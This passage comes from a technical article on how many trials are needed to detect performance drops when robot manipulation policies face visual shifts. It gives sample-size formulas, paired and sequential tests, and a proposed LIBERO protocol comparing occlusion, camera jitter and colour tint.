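where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of about 0.17. The cube trials alone are therefore weak evidence of harm. After 8 successes in 10 normal trials, the shifted result would have to be 2 in 10 or worse to bring p below 0.05.

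On the carrot task, by contrast, success fell from 10 in 10 to 2 in 10 (p-value about 0.0007). Colour jitter clearly harmed this policy on that task, but two tasks provide little evidence of how large the effect would be on others.

Small samples can also hide a real effect. Cowling recorded 19 successes in 40 trials in low light against 20 in normal light, which is compatible with a true drop of more than 20 percentage points. To call a shift harmless, the experimenter should name a tolerable loss in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it. Cui and colleagues did this with a tolerable loss of 5% of normal success. Only the mildest level of LIBERO-RIG passed, with a success ratio of 0.981 and an interval of 0.978 to 0.984.

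### Trials needed to detect a 10-point drop

Suppose success falls from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. With separate, independent trials in each condition, the number needed per condition is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(p₀ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, here 85%. The result is 199 trials per condition, or 398 in all. Rates closer to 50% need even more. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 356 per condition for telling 60% from 70%.

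Pairing can reduce the number. Let D₀ be the share of pairs with different outcomes and g the drop, here 0.10. The number of pairs needed for McNemar's test is then roughly

n = [1.96·√D₀ + 0.84·√(D₀ − g²)]²/g²

| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (the shift only ever turns successes into failures) | 77 |
| 15% | 116 |
| 26% (outcomes in a pair are unrelated) | 202 |

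Pairing saves nothing if the starting state doesn't influence the outcome. A short pilot can estimate the share of pairs that differ.

These figures don't allow for differences between tasks. Suppose the true drop varies from task to task with a standard deviation of τ. With k tasks and N pairs in total, the standard error of the average drop is about

√(τ²/k + (D₀ − g²)/N)

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If τ is 10 points and 15% of pairs differ, detecting an average drop of 10 points takes about 510 pairs spread over 10 tasks, but only about 140 over 40 tasks. Adding tasks is therefore often a better use of robot time than repeating the same ones. If the conclusion is only about the tasks tested, the first term doesn't apply.

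### Current guidance

Published advice is broadly in line with these numbers. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks or for differences below 10 points. With 100 episodes, the uncertainty on a success rate near 90% is about ±6 points, compared with ±19 for 10 episodes. By the formula above, however, 100 pairs in one task would reliably reveal a 10-point drop only if the two outcomes differed in few of the pairs.

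*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that detecting a 20-point difference requires 57 matched pairs. It also finds that 10 is the most common number of real trials per condition among papers that report one.

According to the survey, Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise experimenters to write down the success criteria beforehand, use image overlays to reproduce the starting positions, mix the policies within one session and have someone else score the results. The survey also cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute that uses 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per task, policy and condition.

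Looking at the results after each trial and stopping once p falls below 0.05 produces too many false alarms. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one that keeps a running evidence score X, starting at 1. After each pair of trials, the score changes to

X ← X·(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

For a stress test, r₁ would be the result with normal images and r₀ the result with shifted ones, both between 0 and 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. The experimenter can stop and conclude that the shift lowers performance as soon as the test statistic X reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

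With ξ fixed at 0.5 and results of only 0 or 1, each pair in which only the normal run succeeds multiplies X by 1.5. Eight such pairs in a row give 25.6, which is enough. Partial credit for subgoals often leads to a decision sooner, and in their tests the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. However, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports that even good sequential tests have little chance of detecting gaps below 20 points when the maximum number of trials is small.

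### A protocol for occlusion, jitter and colour

The following plan compares the three shifts for one policy with a scene camera and a wrist camera, on the 40 usual LIBERO tasks.

**Conditions and severities.** There are 15 conditions:

| Condition | Levels | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | ordinary LIBERO |
| Zero severity | – | the perturbation code runs but changes nothing |
| Occlusion | 25%, 50%, 75% of the target hidden | a real object in front of the target, the same object at each level |
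| Clutter control | – | the same object beside the target, hiding nothing |
| Camera displacement | 1°, 2°, 4° | random pan and tilt with this standard deviation, drawn once per episode |
| Camera jitter | 1°, 2°, 4° | the same distribution, drawn anew for each frame |
| Colour | white-point distance of 0.030, 0.060, 0.075 | one tint per episode, in one of eight directions |

The clutter control isolates the effect of hiding the target, and camera displacement isolates the effect of timing. The plan uses a tint because a hue rotation may be impossible to score fairly. A test of the risks at a particular site should use percentiles from that site's logs instead of these severity levels.

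Evaluators should apply movement, shake and colour changes only to the scene camera, and state this next to every result. The occluder is a real object and may also appear in the wrist camera's view, so they should record how much of the target each camera shows. If possible, they should also repeat the test with a version of the policy retrained on the scene camera alone.

The protocol uses 20 starting states for each of the 40 tasks, all chosen so that the object fits at all three occlusion levels and beside the target. Every condition uses the same 800 states, for 12,000 episodes in total. The policy's random seed, preprocessing and number of actions per plan also stay the same. Each camera direction and tint direction is drawn once and scaled up for the higher levels, and all the values are saved before the first run.

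If 15% of pairs differ and the drop varies between tasks by 10 points, 800 pairs are enough to detect an average drop of about 6 points.

To check that the test is valid, evaluators should confirm that the normal score is close to the published one and that the zero-severity score matches the normal score. They should also compare the logged starting states and save the images that enter the network. They can test whether the occluded tasks are possible by running a controller that can correct itself, and should report the scenes where it fails without removing them.

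The main measure is task success. Secondary measures are the first subgoal missed, collisions with the occluder, grasps of the wrong object, and how much the policy's actions differ between normal and shifted images of the same state. To test recovery as well, the evaluation can include the disturbed movements from the two-by-two design at the middle severity.

**Analysis.** Plot success against severity separately for each shift, with intervals from a bootstrap over tasks. Then make three comparisons, chosen in advance:

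1. 50% occlusion against the clutter control
2. 2° jitter against 2° displacement
3. a 0.060 tint against normal images

Each of the three comparisons uses the difference in success between two conditions on every task. If the conditions were equivalent, each task's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The signs are therefore flipped at random 10,000 times, and the p-value is the fraction of repeats in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the real one. Holm's correction for three tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure.

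A shift counts as harmless only if the uncertainty interval for the drop in success rate stays below 5 percentage points. Occlusion, camera jitter and colour change can be ranked against each other only if their severity levels come from the same percentile of a site's logs.

A real-robot test should keep the normal condition, the clutter control and the middle level of each shift, and spread the trials over as many tasks as possible. Each session should mix the conditions in random order, with the camera's exposure and white balance locked. Detecting a drop of 10 points takes at least 116 pairs per comparison, or a sequential test with partial credit. The scorer should work from a separate, unaltered camera, which hides the jitter and the tint but not the occluder.
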